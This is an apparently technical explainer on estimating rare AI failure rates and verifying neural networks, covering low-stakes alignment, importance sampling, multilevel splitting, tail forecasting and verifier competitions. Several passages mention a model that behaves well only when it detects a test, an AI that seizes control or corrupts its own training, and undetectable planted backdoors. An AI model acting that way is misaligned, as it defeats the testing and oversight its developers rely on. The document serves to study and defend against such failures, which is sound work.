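Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives a condition under which nobody has to predict the deployment distribution. In *low stakes alignment*, he calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the average matters, taken over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

His formal version has three quantities. The system makes $T$ decisions, a single decision can change the total value by at most $\rho$, and retraining takes effect after a delay of $k$ decisions. The goal is for the total value to fall short of a well-behaved system's by at most a constant times

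$$\rho k \sqrt{T}.$$

Suppose the developers retrain every night and treat each day's outputs as one decision, so $k = 1$ and $\rho$ is the most damage one day's outputs can do. Ignoring the constant, the total shortfall after 100 days is at most $10\rho$, or an average of a tenth of $\rho$ per day. The bound on the average keeps falling as $T$ grows.

The condition allows point masses. In the mixture, the model fails about 100 times on the first day. Those failures enter the training data, and if retraining works, the model stops failing on $x_0$. If each failure costs 200 dollars, the developers lose about 20,000 dollars. If users move to a different failing input, the same process repeats. But if a single failure does irreversible harm, retraining comes too late, because the first failure occurs within about 15 minutes. An AI system that can seize control or corrupt its own training also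 violates the condition.

Retraining helps only if somebody notices the failures and can correct them quickly. The Pentium met neither requirement, since it gave no sign that an answer was wrong and the only complete repair was a new chip. Christiano's argument assumes an objective that scores each decision correctly, and he regards finding one as the main difficulty. The bound is proven only for convex losses, which neural networks don't have. He expects, on heuristic grounds, that something similar holds for neural networks.

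He also warns that low stakes don't make a situation safe. If every important change has to happen in thousands of small steps, no single decision can do much damage. But if people can't understand what the system is doing, each step can make matters slightly worse without anyone recognising it as a failure.

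## Estimating failure rates too small to sample

When a single failure could do irreversible harm, developers need to know its probability before deployment, even if it is one in a million or less. Drawing inputs from $P$ and counting the share that fail is too slow. If the true failure rate is $p$, the relative standard error after $n$ independent draws is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, so measuring a rate of one in a million to within 10% takes about 100 million runs. With far fewer runs, the tester will probably see no failures and learn only that $p$ is probably below about $3/n$.

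Several methods need far fewer runs. Some concentrate the runs where failures are more likely, then correct the estimate for the uneven sampling. Others extrapolate from cases that came close to failing. All of these methods need some information about where the failures are.

### Drawing from a different distribution

Importance sampling draws inputs from a proposal distribution $Q$ under which failures are more common, then weights the results to undo the change. For a finite set of inputs,

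$$P(F) = \sum_{x \in F} P(x) = \sum_{x \in F} Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The last sum is an average over draws from $Q$ in which a success counts as zero and a failure counts as $w(x) = P(x)/Q(x)$. The estimate from $n$ draws is therefore

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{x_i \in F\}\, w(x_i).$$

For smooth distributions, the densities take the place of $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$.

The formula divides by $Q(x)$, so $Q(x)$ must be positive at every failing input that $P$ can produce. If $Q(x)$ is zero at some of them, the estimate converges to the probability of the remaining failures, and more draws won't reveal the underestimate. $Q(x)$ can be zero at inputs on which the model succeeds, since these add nothing to the sum.

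For example, let $P$ be uniform on $[0,1]$ and let the model fail on an interval of length one millionth that starts at 0.5. A tester who suspects failures near 0.5 takes half the draws from all of $[0,1]$ and half from the interval between 0.4999 and 0.5001. In that interval the density of $Q$ is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 5{,}000 = 2{,}500.5$, so each failure has a weight of about 0.0004. In 10,000 draws the tester will see about 25 failures, which gives an estimate of $25 \times 0.0004 / 10{,}000$, or one in a million. The relative standard error is about 20%, which direct sampling would need 25 million draws to match.

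Now suppose the model also fails on an equally short interval near 0.9, which the tester doesn't suspect. $Q$ covers it, so the method's requirement holds, but there is only a 0.5% chance that any of 10,000 draws lands there. In the other 99.5% of cases, the tester reports a failure rate of about one in a million when the true rate is two in a million, and can't detect the error from the data. When a draw does land there, it has weight 2, and the estimate is about 100 times too high. The estimator is still unbiased, but this means only that its average over many repetitions is exactly right.

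The ideal proposal is $P$ restricted to the failures,

$$Q^*(x) = \frac{\mathbf{1}\{x \in F\}\,P(x)}{P(F)}.$$

Every draw from $Q^*$ fails and has weight $P(F)$, so a single run would give the exact answer. But the tester would already have to know $F$ and $P(F)$ to write $Q^*$ down, so practical methods try to approximate it.

### Learning the proposal from observed failures

The cross-entropy method searches a chosen family of simple distributions for the member $Q$ with the smallest KL divergence $D(Q^*\,\|\,Q)$. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, applied it to arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, a standard school-level benchmark. They turned problems into nine templates with blanks for names and numbers, and generated about 100,000 versions of each template. $P$ makes all versions equally likely. A model fails on a version if the most common of its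 $K$ answers is wrong.

Their $Q$ fills each blank independently, so $\log Q(z) = \sum_i \log Q_i(z_i)$, where $z_i$ is the value in blank $i$. Minimising the divergence then means maximising the average of $\log Q_i(z_i)$ under $Q^*$ for each blank separately. The best $Q_i$ gives each value a probability equal to its share of all failures. The method estimates these shares in rounds:

1. Start with every value of every blank equally likely.
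2. Draw a batch of problems from the current $Q$, run the model and keep the failures.
3. For each blank, compute the share of failures with each value, counting each failure with weight $P/Q$.
4. Move $Q$ a tenth of the way towards these shares. If the batch contained no failures, leave $Q$ unchanged.
5. After ten rounds, mix $Q$ with a fraction $\lambda$ of $P$, and use the mixture for importance sampling.

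The mixing in the last step keeps every weight below $1/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 10\%$, no single failure can count more than ten times.

The method works well only if failures cluster, and in these experiments they often did. The table lists one template for each of three models, along with the largest reduction in runs compared with uniform sampling at equal precision.

| Model | Value that most failures share | Share of failures | Largest saving on that template |
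|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 2/7 as the fraction of balls that are blue | 82% | 5 times |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1 as the number of cups of water in a ratio | 86% | 7 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 35 as an area | 81% | 156 times |

On its template, gpt-oss computed two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. Gemini repeatedly got $35 \times 43$ wrong. Gemini's failures were highly concentrated in at least two blanks at once, which probably explains part of its much larger saving.

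The factor of 156 is an outlier. The largest saving for any other pair of model and template was a factor of 17, and many were below 3. Even on Gemini's template, the saving nearly disappeared when Kim and colleagues took a majority vote over 4 answers instead of 16, because a smaller vote lets through more chance errors, which don't cluster. To limit the number of model calls, they simulated repeated runs by resampling a stored pool of answers to each problem.

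The estimates separate models that look the same on the ordinary benchmark. On one template, all three models were right more than 99.9% of the time, but their estimated failure rates were 0.025% for gpt-oss, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen. For some pairs of model and template, a million draws produced no failure. With no failures to work from, the method gave only an upper bound of 0.00053% on the failure rate.

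### Reaching a rare event in steps

Multilevel splitting doesn't need a failure at the start. It needs a score $s(x)$ that measures how close an input comes to failing, with failure at $s(x) \ge \tau$. For thresholds $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_m = \tau$,

$$P(F) = \Pr[s \ge L_1]\;\prod_{k=2}^{m} \Pr[s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}].$$

A probability of one in a billion becomes a product of nine probabilities of one in ten, each of which a small sample can estimate. A common version works as follows:

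1. Draw 1,000 inputs from $P$ and score them.
2. Set the threshold at the score that the top 10% reach, and discard the rest.
3. Make small random changes to the 100 survivors. Accept or reject each change by a rule that keeps the inputs distributed like $P$ above the threshold, and continue until there are 1,000 inputs again.
4. Repeat from step 2 until at least 10% of the inputs fail.
5. Multiply 0.1 for each threshold by the final share of failures.

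Suppose the model fails within half a billionth of 0.5, $P$ is uniform on $[0,1]$, and the score rises steadily as $x$ approaches 0.5. The first threshold keeps inputs within 0.05 of 0.5, the second keeps those within 0.005, and each later threshold narrows the range by another factor of ten. After eight thresholds, a tenth of the remaining inputs fail, so the estimate is $0.1^8 \times 0.1 = 10^{-9}$. With 1,000 inputs per level, this takes about 8,200 runs, because each new level reuses the 100 survivors from the previous one. Direct sampling would take three billion runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

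Eshra and colleagues use splitting in RARETRAP, a system that needs only a model's replies. They study "over-generation", among other behaviours, in which a model answers a short prompt with at least 20,000 tokens. The score is the length of the reply. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the successive thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the last group reached 20,000. The estimate is $0.1^3 \times 0.335$, or about one prompt in 3,000, from 3,700 runs. The same number of direct draws would have had a 29% chance of missing the behaviour entirely. For GPT-5.4 the estimate was 1.3%.

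These rates refer to an artificial prompt distribution. RARETRAP draws 200 random numbers and converts them into 40 tokens using the embeddings of a helper model, so the prompts need not make sense. Changing the helper can change the estimated rate by up to two orders of magnitude. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B over-generated on 54.5% of prompts built from its own embeddings, but on 0.9% of those built from a small Qwen model's. Eshra and colleagues present the figures as a common basis for comparing models and caution against reading them as rates in real use. The method agreed with direct sampling in the four set-ups where they checked it and both were feasible, but they make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events.

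### Rare outputs on a fixed input

The examples so far concern rare inputs, but a model may also fail on an ordinary input in a small share of runs. To estimate that share, the tester needs a proposal distribution over the model's replies instead of its inputs.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates $p(x)$, the probability that a model fails on a fixed prompt $x$. The paper first shows that a single reply is a poor guide to this probability. Five models were given 313 requests that they should refuse. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it wrote one reply to each, always choosing its most likely next token. When it wrote 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

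They propose sampling replies from a modified copy of the model that misbehaves more often, and weighting each bad reply by its probability under the original divided by its probability under the copy. The copy must be able to produce every bad reply that the original can. It should also stay close to the original, because small differences in token probabilities multiply over a reply. If the original gives each of 100 tokens a probability 10% lower than the copy does, the weight is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003. Estimates then depend on a few replies with unusually large weights.

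Angell and colleagues used a copy tuned to limit this problem. They matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. The method needs access to the model's weights and an automatic judge of what counts as bad, and the judge's errors carry over into the estimate.

They also found that ordinary rewording can change $p(x)$ enormously. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate was about one in eight million, but it rose to 28% for the worst of 25 rewordings with much the same meaning. Drawing 10,000 direct samples is enough to check the 28% easily, but too few to check the smallest estimates. A low failure probability for one prompt is therefore weak evidence about similar prompts.

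Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrow a technique from statistical physics. They ask how often a small model trained on children's stories continues a fixed prompt with text that is very hard to read. If $\phi(y)$ is the reading difficulty of a continuation $y$, they sample from the tilted distribution

$$p_\lambda(y) = \frac{e^{-\lambda \phi(y)}\,p(y)}{Z(\lambda)},$$

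where $p(y)$ is the model's own probability and $Z(\lambda)$ makes the total equal one. A negative $\lambda$ favours difficult text. If $\phi$ had a standard normal distribution, values above 5 would occur about three times in ten million. With $\lambda = -5$ the tilted distribution has its centre at 5, so half of the samples are that extreme.

To sample from it, they cut a story at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result by a rule that favours the desired difficulty. They combine samples from several values of $\lambda$ to cover the range from typical to extreme text. They also estimate the unknown constants $Z(\lambda)$ together with the probability of interest. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) leaves the model's word choices unchanged and requires no extra training. It moves sampling effort towards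 unfinished replies that seem more likely to end in the rare event.

### Forecasting the worst query

Jones and colleagues account for both kinds of rarity by measuring the failure probability $p(x)$ of each query in a small test, then forecasting the highest value among a much larger number of queries. The larger set may contain a query that usually fails even if every query in the test nearly always succeeds.

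They convert each probability into a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries with a score above $\psi$. For high scores they assume a straight line,

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b,$$

with negative $a$, and fit it to the ten highest scores in the test. Let $\psi_n$ be the score that one query in $n$ exceeds. By definition $S(\psi_n) = 1/n$, so $-\ln n = a\psi_n + b$ and

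$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}.$$

The paper prints $\ln n - b$, but the line before it implies $\ln n + b$. The error is probably only in the printed formula, since the forecasts were fairly accurate.

The sign makes a large difference to the forecast. Suppose one query in 100 has a failure probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability above 0.1%. Between these points, $-\ln p$ falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. A straight line for $\ln S$ means that $-\ln p$ falls by the same factor every time $n$ grows tenfold. The forecast is therefore that one query in 10,000 has a failure probability above 0.56%, and one in 100,000 has a failure probability above 2.1%. With the printed sign, the last figure would be 98.6%.

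The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three types of distribution. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, under which the probability of exceeding a high value $\psi$ is

$$1 - \exp\!\big(-e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}\big) \approx e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}.$$

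Its logarithm is linear in $\psi$, with $a = -1/\beta$ and $b = \mu/\beta$. A given model's scores are not guaranteed to belong to the Gumbel type. The paper argues for this assumption by analogy with the regular way language models' errors shrink with more training, and then tests it.

In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the predicted maximum was within one order of magnitude of the true one in 86% of the misuse cases, which involved requests for information that the models should withhold. Across all test sizes, deployment sizes and models, the share was 72%. The method underestimated the true maximum 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was worse for safety because it underestimated the maximum 72% of the time.

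The total risk across queries matters as well as the maximum. If 90,000 queries each fail with probability one in 100,000, no single query looks dangerous, but the chance of at least one failure is $1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{90{,}000}$, or 59%. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk from the same fitted curve.

The forecasts depend on a line determined by ten scores, so a different random test can give quite a different answer. Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one specific reply, which can be read directly from the model, although many other replies would also have been failures. Importance sampling over replies, as in the work of Angell and colleagues, could give better estimates. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test.

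### Estimating without finding a failure

Importance sampling returns zero unless the tester finds at least one failing input. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared it with an approach that doesn't need a failing input. Wu and Hilton worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests estimation methods on three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight distributions of random text in which each token (a word or fragment) is independent of the others. The rare event is that the model's top choice for the next token is one particular token. For each model and distribution, the paper uses 256 such targets with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The true values come from $2^{32}$ (4.3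 billion) runs, but each method was allowed only $2^{16}$ (65,536).

Two proposal distributions were tested for importance sampling. The first treats each position in the text separately and favours tokens that tend to raise the model's score for the target. The second walks through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can pick up combinations such as two matching words. The first did better on the smaller models, and the second on the larger ones.

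Activation extrapolation looks at activations, the numbers that a network computes on its way to an answer. The better of the two versions has four steps:

1. Run the model on $n$ random inputs and record the final activation vector for each.
2. Split each vector into a part $a$ along a chosen direction and a remainder $b$, so that the two parts are uncorrelated across the sample.
3. Assume that the parts are independent, and combine every $a$ with every $b$ to get $n^2$ artificial vectors.
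4. Report the share of artificial vectors that would produce the target.

Pairing every $a$ with every $b$ from 65,536 runs gives 4.3 billion combinations. Suppose the target requires an unusual $a$ and an unusual $b$, each of which occurs once in 10,000 inputs. The sample will contain six or seven of each, but probably no input with both. About 43 of the combinations will have both, which gives an estimate of one in 100 million. This is correct if the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If the two unusual parts never occur together, the true probability is zero, and if they occur together once in a million inputs, the estimate is 100 times too low.

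In the experiments, this method did worse than both importance samplers but better than a cruder method that fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The cruder method was barely better than always giving the same estimate.

The ranking depends on how one scores an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$. Wu and Hilton used

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1,$$

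which is about 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero has an infinite penalty, so they first adjusted the outputs of each method with a fitted curve. That adjustment uses the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have in practice.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replace this score with

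$$\int_{p}^{\hat p} \frac{t - p}{(t + \varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt.$$

With $\alpha = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, the loss is the same as before. A positive $\varepsilon$ makes the penalty for an estimate of zero finite. If $\varepsilon$ is 1% of $p$ and $\alpha = 2$, that penalty is about 95. The loss penalizes underestimates more than overestimates when $\alpha$ is above 1.5, and does the opposite when $\alpha$ is below 1.5.

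Parulekar and Liu also apply splitting to activations instead of text. Their method fits a distribution to observed activation vectors, giving extreme values more probability than a bell curve would, then moves a population of vectors step by step towards the target. It avoids the earlier method's assumption that the parts of a vector are independent, which they blame for that method's overestimates. When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat the strongest competitor on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the score penalized underestimates heavily, the method that assumes independence could win because it tends to overestimate. A tester auditing for catastrophes might reasonably prefer it for that reason. The accuracy of the splitting estimate also depends on how well the fitted distribution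 matches the real activations.

### A failure without warning signs

In the splitting example, the score rose steadily towards the failure at 0.5. Suppose instead that the model fails on the same interval, one billionth wide, but its score is 1 inside the interval and 0 everywhere else. The failure rate is still one in a billion.

Splitting now can't pick out the 10% of inputs closest to failing, because all 1,000 have the same score, and small random changes don't steer them toward the failure. A misleading score is worse, because if it has a harmless peak at 0.2, the whole population moves there and away from the failure.

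The cross-entropy method updates its sampling distribution $Q$ only from failures. Ten rounds of 100,000 draws have a 0.1% chance of hitting the interval, and if they all miss, $Q$ stays uniform. Extreme-value forecasting also misses the failure if every tested query has the same negligible failure probability. The ten highest scores are then identical and give no slope to extrapolate, even though one untested query fails every time. Activation extrapolation builds its artificial vectors by recombining sampled activations, so it misses unusual activations that occur only inside the interval.

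A tester who already suspects a failure at 0.5 can sample there and use importance sampling to estimate the failure rate accurately. That suspicion has to come from outside the data, for example from reading the code.

These methods fail on a null set for a different reason. They all estimate $P(F)$, and if $P(F) = 0$, the correct estimate is zero. A tester can choose a $Q$ that produces the failing input half the time, but that input then has weight zero, as in the earlier example with the point 0.5. Splitting with a helpful score gets closer to an isolated failure at 0.5 but never reaches it on the real line, so the process continues forever, with each level multiplying the estimate by 0.1.

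On a computer with $2^{53}$ possible values, the process reaches exactly 0.5 after about 16 levels. The estimate is close to $10^{-16}$, which is correct under $P$. But if 1% of users enter 0.5, the failure rate in use is 1%. The failing input that the tester found is far more useful than the estimate.

### Can it work in general?

ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* argues for an estimator that could guard against worst-case behaviour. The hardest case it considers is a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test. A developer could choose an input distribution broad enough to give every possible deployment input some probability, however small, and then estimate the probability of a catastrophic output under that distribution. Such distributions exist for text, so every possible failure would have a nonzero probability.

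But the estimator would have to distinguish extremely small probabilities from zero. There are $10^{500}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens, so a distribution that covers all of them has to give most of them a probability of around $10^{-500}$ or less. Wu and Hilton also note that, to avoid false alarms, the definition of a catastrophe must exclude anything the model could do by accident.

A method that only runs the model can't reliably distinguish a tiny failure probability from zero, because a model with one hidden trigger and a model without it almost always give the same outputs on every input tested. A method that reads the weights could in principle tell them apart. But deciding whether any input makes a given circuit output 1 is the satisfiability problem, and no known polynomial-time algorithm always solves it. A polynomial-time estimator that always distinguished zero from positive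 probabilities would be such an algorithm.

To estimate failure rates too small to sample, ARC gives up certainty and reasons from plausible assumptions of independence. Its example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard hash function that scrambles its input into a 256-bit output. Finding an input that produces a given output is infeasible, so importance sampling estimates that output's probability as zero. But if we treat the outputs as random, we can estimate the probability of each one at about $2^{-256}$ without finding an input that produces it.

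Treating hash outputs as random can make the estimate far too low. In a variant of the example, inputs consist of 128 random bits, and a program fails only if the SHA-256 value of its input equals a stored number. Treating the outputs as random again gives a failure rate of $2^{-256}$. But if somebody picked a secret input and stored its SHA-256 value, that input fails, so the true failure rate is at least $2^{-128}$, which is about $3 \times 10^{38}$ times the estimate. Anyone who has the secret input can cause the failure every time, but without it there is no known practical way to tell this program from one with a randomly chosen stored number.

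Supporters can reply that an estimator only has to work for networks that training produces, not for every conceivable program. The evidence for those networks is mixed. The failures in the arithmetic templates clustered, and the highest failure probabilities in the forecasting experiments mostly followed a regular curve, but a harmless rewording raised one request's failure probability by a factor of about two million. A developer or attacker may also plant a trigger, in which case experience with ordinary training is little help.

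So far, methods that have to find a failure have done better than ARC's alternative, activation extrapolation, in a setting that ARC describes as restrictive. The inputs were strings of independent tokens, and each output was a single token, which a simple filter could block. ARC still prefers activation extrapolation as a research direction because developers could train a model to lower the estimate. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate amounts to training on the failures already found, which is a long-established technique. Training against an estimate that doesn't depend on finding failures might also reduce those that no search can reach.

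Such an estimate is hard to check. If the true probability is one in a billion, the 4.3 billion runs behind the comparison contain only about four events, so the "true" value has a standard error of nearly 50%. For an event a thousand times rarer, the same check would take trillions of runs.

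## Search, proof and smoothing

To find out whether a failure exists, rather than how often it occurs, a tester can use an optimiser to choose inputs instead of drawing them at random, or use a proof that covers a whole region of inputs. Developers can also change how they use a model so that its answer to an input doesn't depend on that input alone.

### Search as a series of point-mass tests

Running a model on one input $x$ measures its average loss under the point mass $\delta_x$. A search runs many such tests and uses earlier results to choose the next input. The pass/fail loss is little help in choosing it, because the loss is usually the same for an input and its neighbours. For a classifier, the search instead looks for inputs with a larger $m(x)$, the highest wrong-class score minus the right-class score, which is positive when the classifier fails.

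Projected gradient search is the standard method for images. Let $B$ be the permitted set, for example all images whose pixel values differ from a given photograph's by at most $\varepsilon$.

1. Start at a random image in $B$.
2. Compute the gradient $\nabla m(x)$, which shows how fast the wrong class gains as each pixel value changes.
3. Move every pixel value a small step $\eta$ in the direction that helps the wrong class.
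4. If a value has left the permitted range, set it to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection, $\Pi_B$.
5. Stop if $m(x) > 0$. Otherwise return to step 2, and after a fixed number of steps start again from another random image.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_B\big(x_t + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla m(x_t)\big).$$

Computing one gradient takes about as much compute as a few runs of the model and gives the slope for every pixel value at once. Suppose $m$ is roughly linear on $B$ and all 3,072 slopes of a small colour image have the same size $c$. Moving each value by $\varepsilon$ in the right direction raises $m$ by $3{,}072\,c\varepsilon$. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and $m$ typically moves by only $\sqrt{3{,}072}\,c\varepsilon$, about 55 times less. This is why a search could find errors on the concentric spheres that had not turned up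 in 20 million random points.

Like splitting, gradient search needs a score that rises towards the failure. If a model fails only at 0.5 and the score is constant at every other input, the gradient is zero at those inputs and the search never moves.

Text is harder to search because tokens are discrete. The score has a gradient with respect to each token's embedding, but a small step along it normally leads to a vector that belongs to no token. The search can still use the gradient to rank replacements. If $e$ is the current token's embedding and $e'$ a candidate's, the predicted change in the score is $(e' - e)\cdot\nabla m$. This prediction is reliable only for small moves, and swapping a token is a large one, so the search has to run the model on the best candidates to measure the actual change. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a 100-token prompt has 10 million single-token replacements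 and about $5 \times 10^{13}$ double ones. If a failure needs two particular tokens together, testing either replacement alone may give no sign of it.

### Hits and misses

If a search finds an input on which the model fails, anyone can confirm the failure by running the model on that input. Without further assumptions, a search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists.

In practice, gradient search finds many failures. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026), a paper on proof tools, reports tests on four sets of problems with image classifiers of 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters. Before the slower proof stage began, gradient search had found a failing input for every problem known to have one. The problems that remained undecided could still have failing inputs.

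But failures can also be hard to find by design. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a yearly contest in which tools must either prove that a network has a stated property or produce a counterexample. One set of problems, SoundnessBench, contains failures that its developers chose to be hard for gradient search to find. Every problem in the set has a counterexample, so a tool that reports a proof probably has a bug.

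One of the contestants, SobolBox, spreads test points evenly over the region, improves the most extreme ones by local search and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. Its own description calls this verdict high-confidence but unsound. The organisers counted 55 SobolBox answers as wrong or lacking a counterexample when they required an exact violation, and 437 when they allowed a tolerance of one millionth. The tolerance therefore accounts for the other 382. The winning tool had no wrong answers under either rule.

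Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant failures that no efficient search will find.

### Covering a region with a grid

A tester can conclude more from a successful test if they know how fast the model's output can change. If $m$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ and the right class leads by at least $a$ at every tested input, then the model has no failures within distance $a/L$ of any tested input.

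To cover the whole unit cube in $d$ dimensions, divide it into $k^d$ small cubes of side $1/k$ and test the centre of each. The points farthest from a centre are the corners, at distance $\sqrt{d}/(2k)$. This distance must be at most $a/L$, so $k$ must be at least $L\sqrt{d}/(2a)$, and the number of tests is

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{L\sqrt{d}}{2a} \right\rceil^{d}.$$

A more efficient arrangement can use fewer points, but the balls of radius $a/L$ around them must still cover the cube. The number of points is therefore at least 1 divided by the volume of one ball. The table uses $a/L = 0.1$.

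| Dimensions | Points in the grid | Minimum for any arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 64 | 32 |
| 3 | 729 | 239 |
| 10 | 1.1 trillion | 3.9 billion |
| 784 (28×28 grey image) | about $10^{1683}$ | about $10^{1437}$ |

If the known value of $L$ is ten times too high, the grid needs about $10^d$ times as many points.

When a grid is feasible, it covers every input, including those in null sets, but that depends on the assumption about $L$, which already rules out a model that fails only at 0.5 and is clearly right everywhere else. The tester has to get a valid $L$ from the model's weights or code, because the steepest slope in a sample is not a safe estimate. For the tent function one millionth wide, that estimate is zero unless a sampled point lands on the tent.

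### Bounds that hold at every point

Verification tools avoid the grid by computing with whole regions instead of single points. The simplest technique, interval bound propagation, starts with a lower and an upper limit for each input and works out limits for each layer in turn. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the rule for a linear layer $y = Wx + b$ whose inputs lie between $l_x$ and $u_x$:

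$$l_y = W^+ l_x + W^- u_x + b, \qquad u_y = W^+ u_x + W^- l_x + b.$$

Here $W^+$ keeps the positive weights and $W^-$ the negative ones. An output is lowest when the inputs with positive weights are at their minimum and those with negative weights at their maximum. A ReLU turns the limits $l$ and $u$ into $\max(l,0)$ and $\max(u,0)$.

Their example has two inputs between $-1$ and 1 and computes

$$y_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad z = y_1 + y_2.$$

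The rule puts $y_1$ and $y_2$ between $-2$ and 2, so $z$ is between $-4$ and 4. If the model fails only when $z > 5$, it never fails on this square. This proof covers every point in the square, including null sets such as the diagonal and the point $(0.5, 0.5)$, because it uses only the limits on $x_1$ and $x_2$ and no probability distribution.

Now suppose the model fails when $z > 3$. The upper limit of 4 is too weak to exclude this, so the tool returns "unknown", even though $z = 2x_1$ never exceeds 2. The limit is weak because interval arithmetic bounds $y_1$ and $y_2$ separately, without accounting for their shared input $x_2$. One is largest at $x_2 = 1$ and the other at $x_2 = -1$, so they can't both reach their maximums at once.

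One remedy is to split the range of $x_2$ into $k$ equal pieces and apply the rule to each, which gives every piece an upper limit of $2 + 2/k$. Two pieces are enough to prove $z \le 3$, but proving $z \le 2.01$ takes 200. The CROWN method works better here because it bounds each quantity by linear functions of the original inputs. The two $x_2$ terms then cancel, and the limit is exactly 2.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of something false, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete. Complete tools use branch and bound, which combines bounds with splitting. They may split the input region, or split on a ReLU whose state is uncertain by treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on the leading tool, notes that a graphics processor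 can handle tens of thousands of these pieces at once.

Splitting finds the tent function's failure quickly. The graph is straight except at its three corners, so the verifier can easily compute exact limits for any piece without a corner and discard it. After at most 20 rounds of halving, the remaining pieces are narrower than the failure interval, and testing their endpoints reveals the failure. Random testing would need about three million draws to find it.

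Vorobyov and Ilyushin recount that deciding whether a ReLU network has such a property is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Thirty uncertain ReLUs allow about a billion on-off combinations, although good bounds usually rule out most of them without the need to check each one.

### What neural-network verifiers can handle

The problems in the 2025 competition give an idea of the scale.

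| Problem set | Inputs | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 13,000 | The network gives suitable turn advice throughout a range of flight situations |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 30 | 4,000 | Every vector in a box gets the same label |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | Changing each pixel value by up to 1/255 doesn't change the label |
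| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | Small pixel changes don't change the label |
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 17,000–67 million | The output stays on one side of a given number |
| VGG16 image classifier | 150,528 | 138 million | Changes to between one and all of the pixel values don't change the label |

The tools did not solve all of these problems. The winner of the main track, α,β-CROWN, completed 1,493 proofs and found 1,082 counterexamples. It also won in 2026, against twelve other tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

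Some of this is real progress. The original tests on the aircraft networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each. Another set of problems requires a proof that covers a control system's entire range of states, which random testing can't provide.

Proofs about image classifiers cover much less. A typical one shows only that the label stays the same within a tiny box around one photograph. In one set of problems, the proof covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre.

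The gap is even larger for language. safeNLP takes a sentence, generates rewordings, converts them all into vectors and draws the smallest box that contains them. A proof covers the infinitely many vectors in the box, most of which may not correspond to any sentence, but it can miss a rewording whose vector falls outside. It also covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produces the vectors. The largest network in the table has about one five-thousandth as many parameters as the language model DeepSeek-V3-0324.

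Memory is one obstacle to computing bounds for larger networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons whose weights alone take up about 4 gigabytes. Dividing the computation between two processors cut the peak memory on each from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But this method falls back on interval bounds in deeper networks, and on a six-layer network its bounds were off by about 750. A second method, which divides only the stored weights, gave exactly the same bounds as a single processor and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39%.

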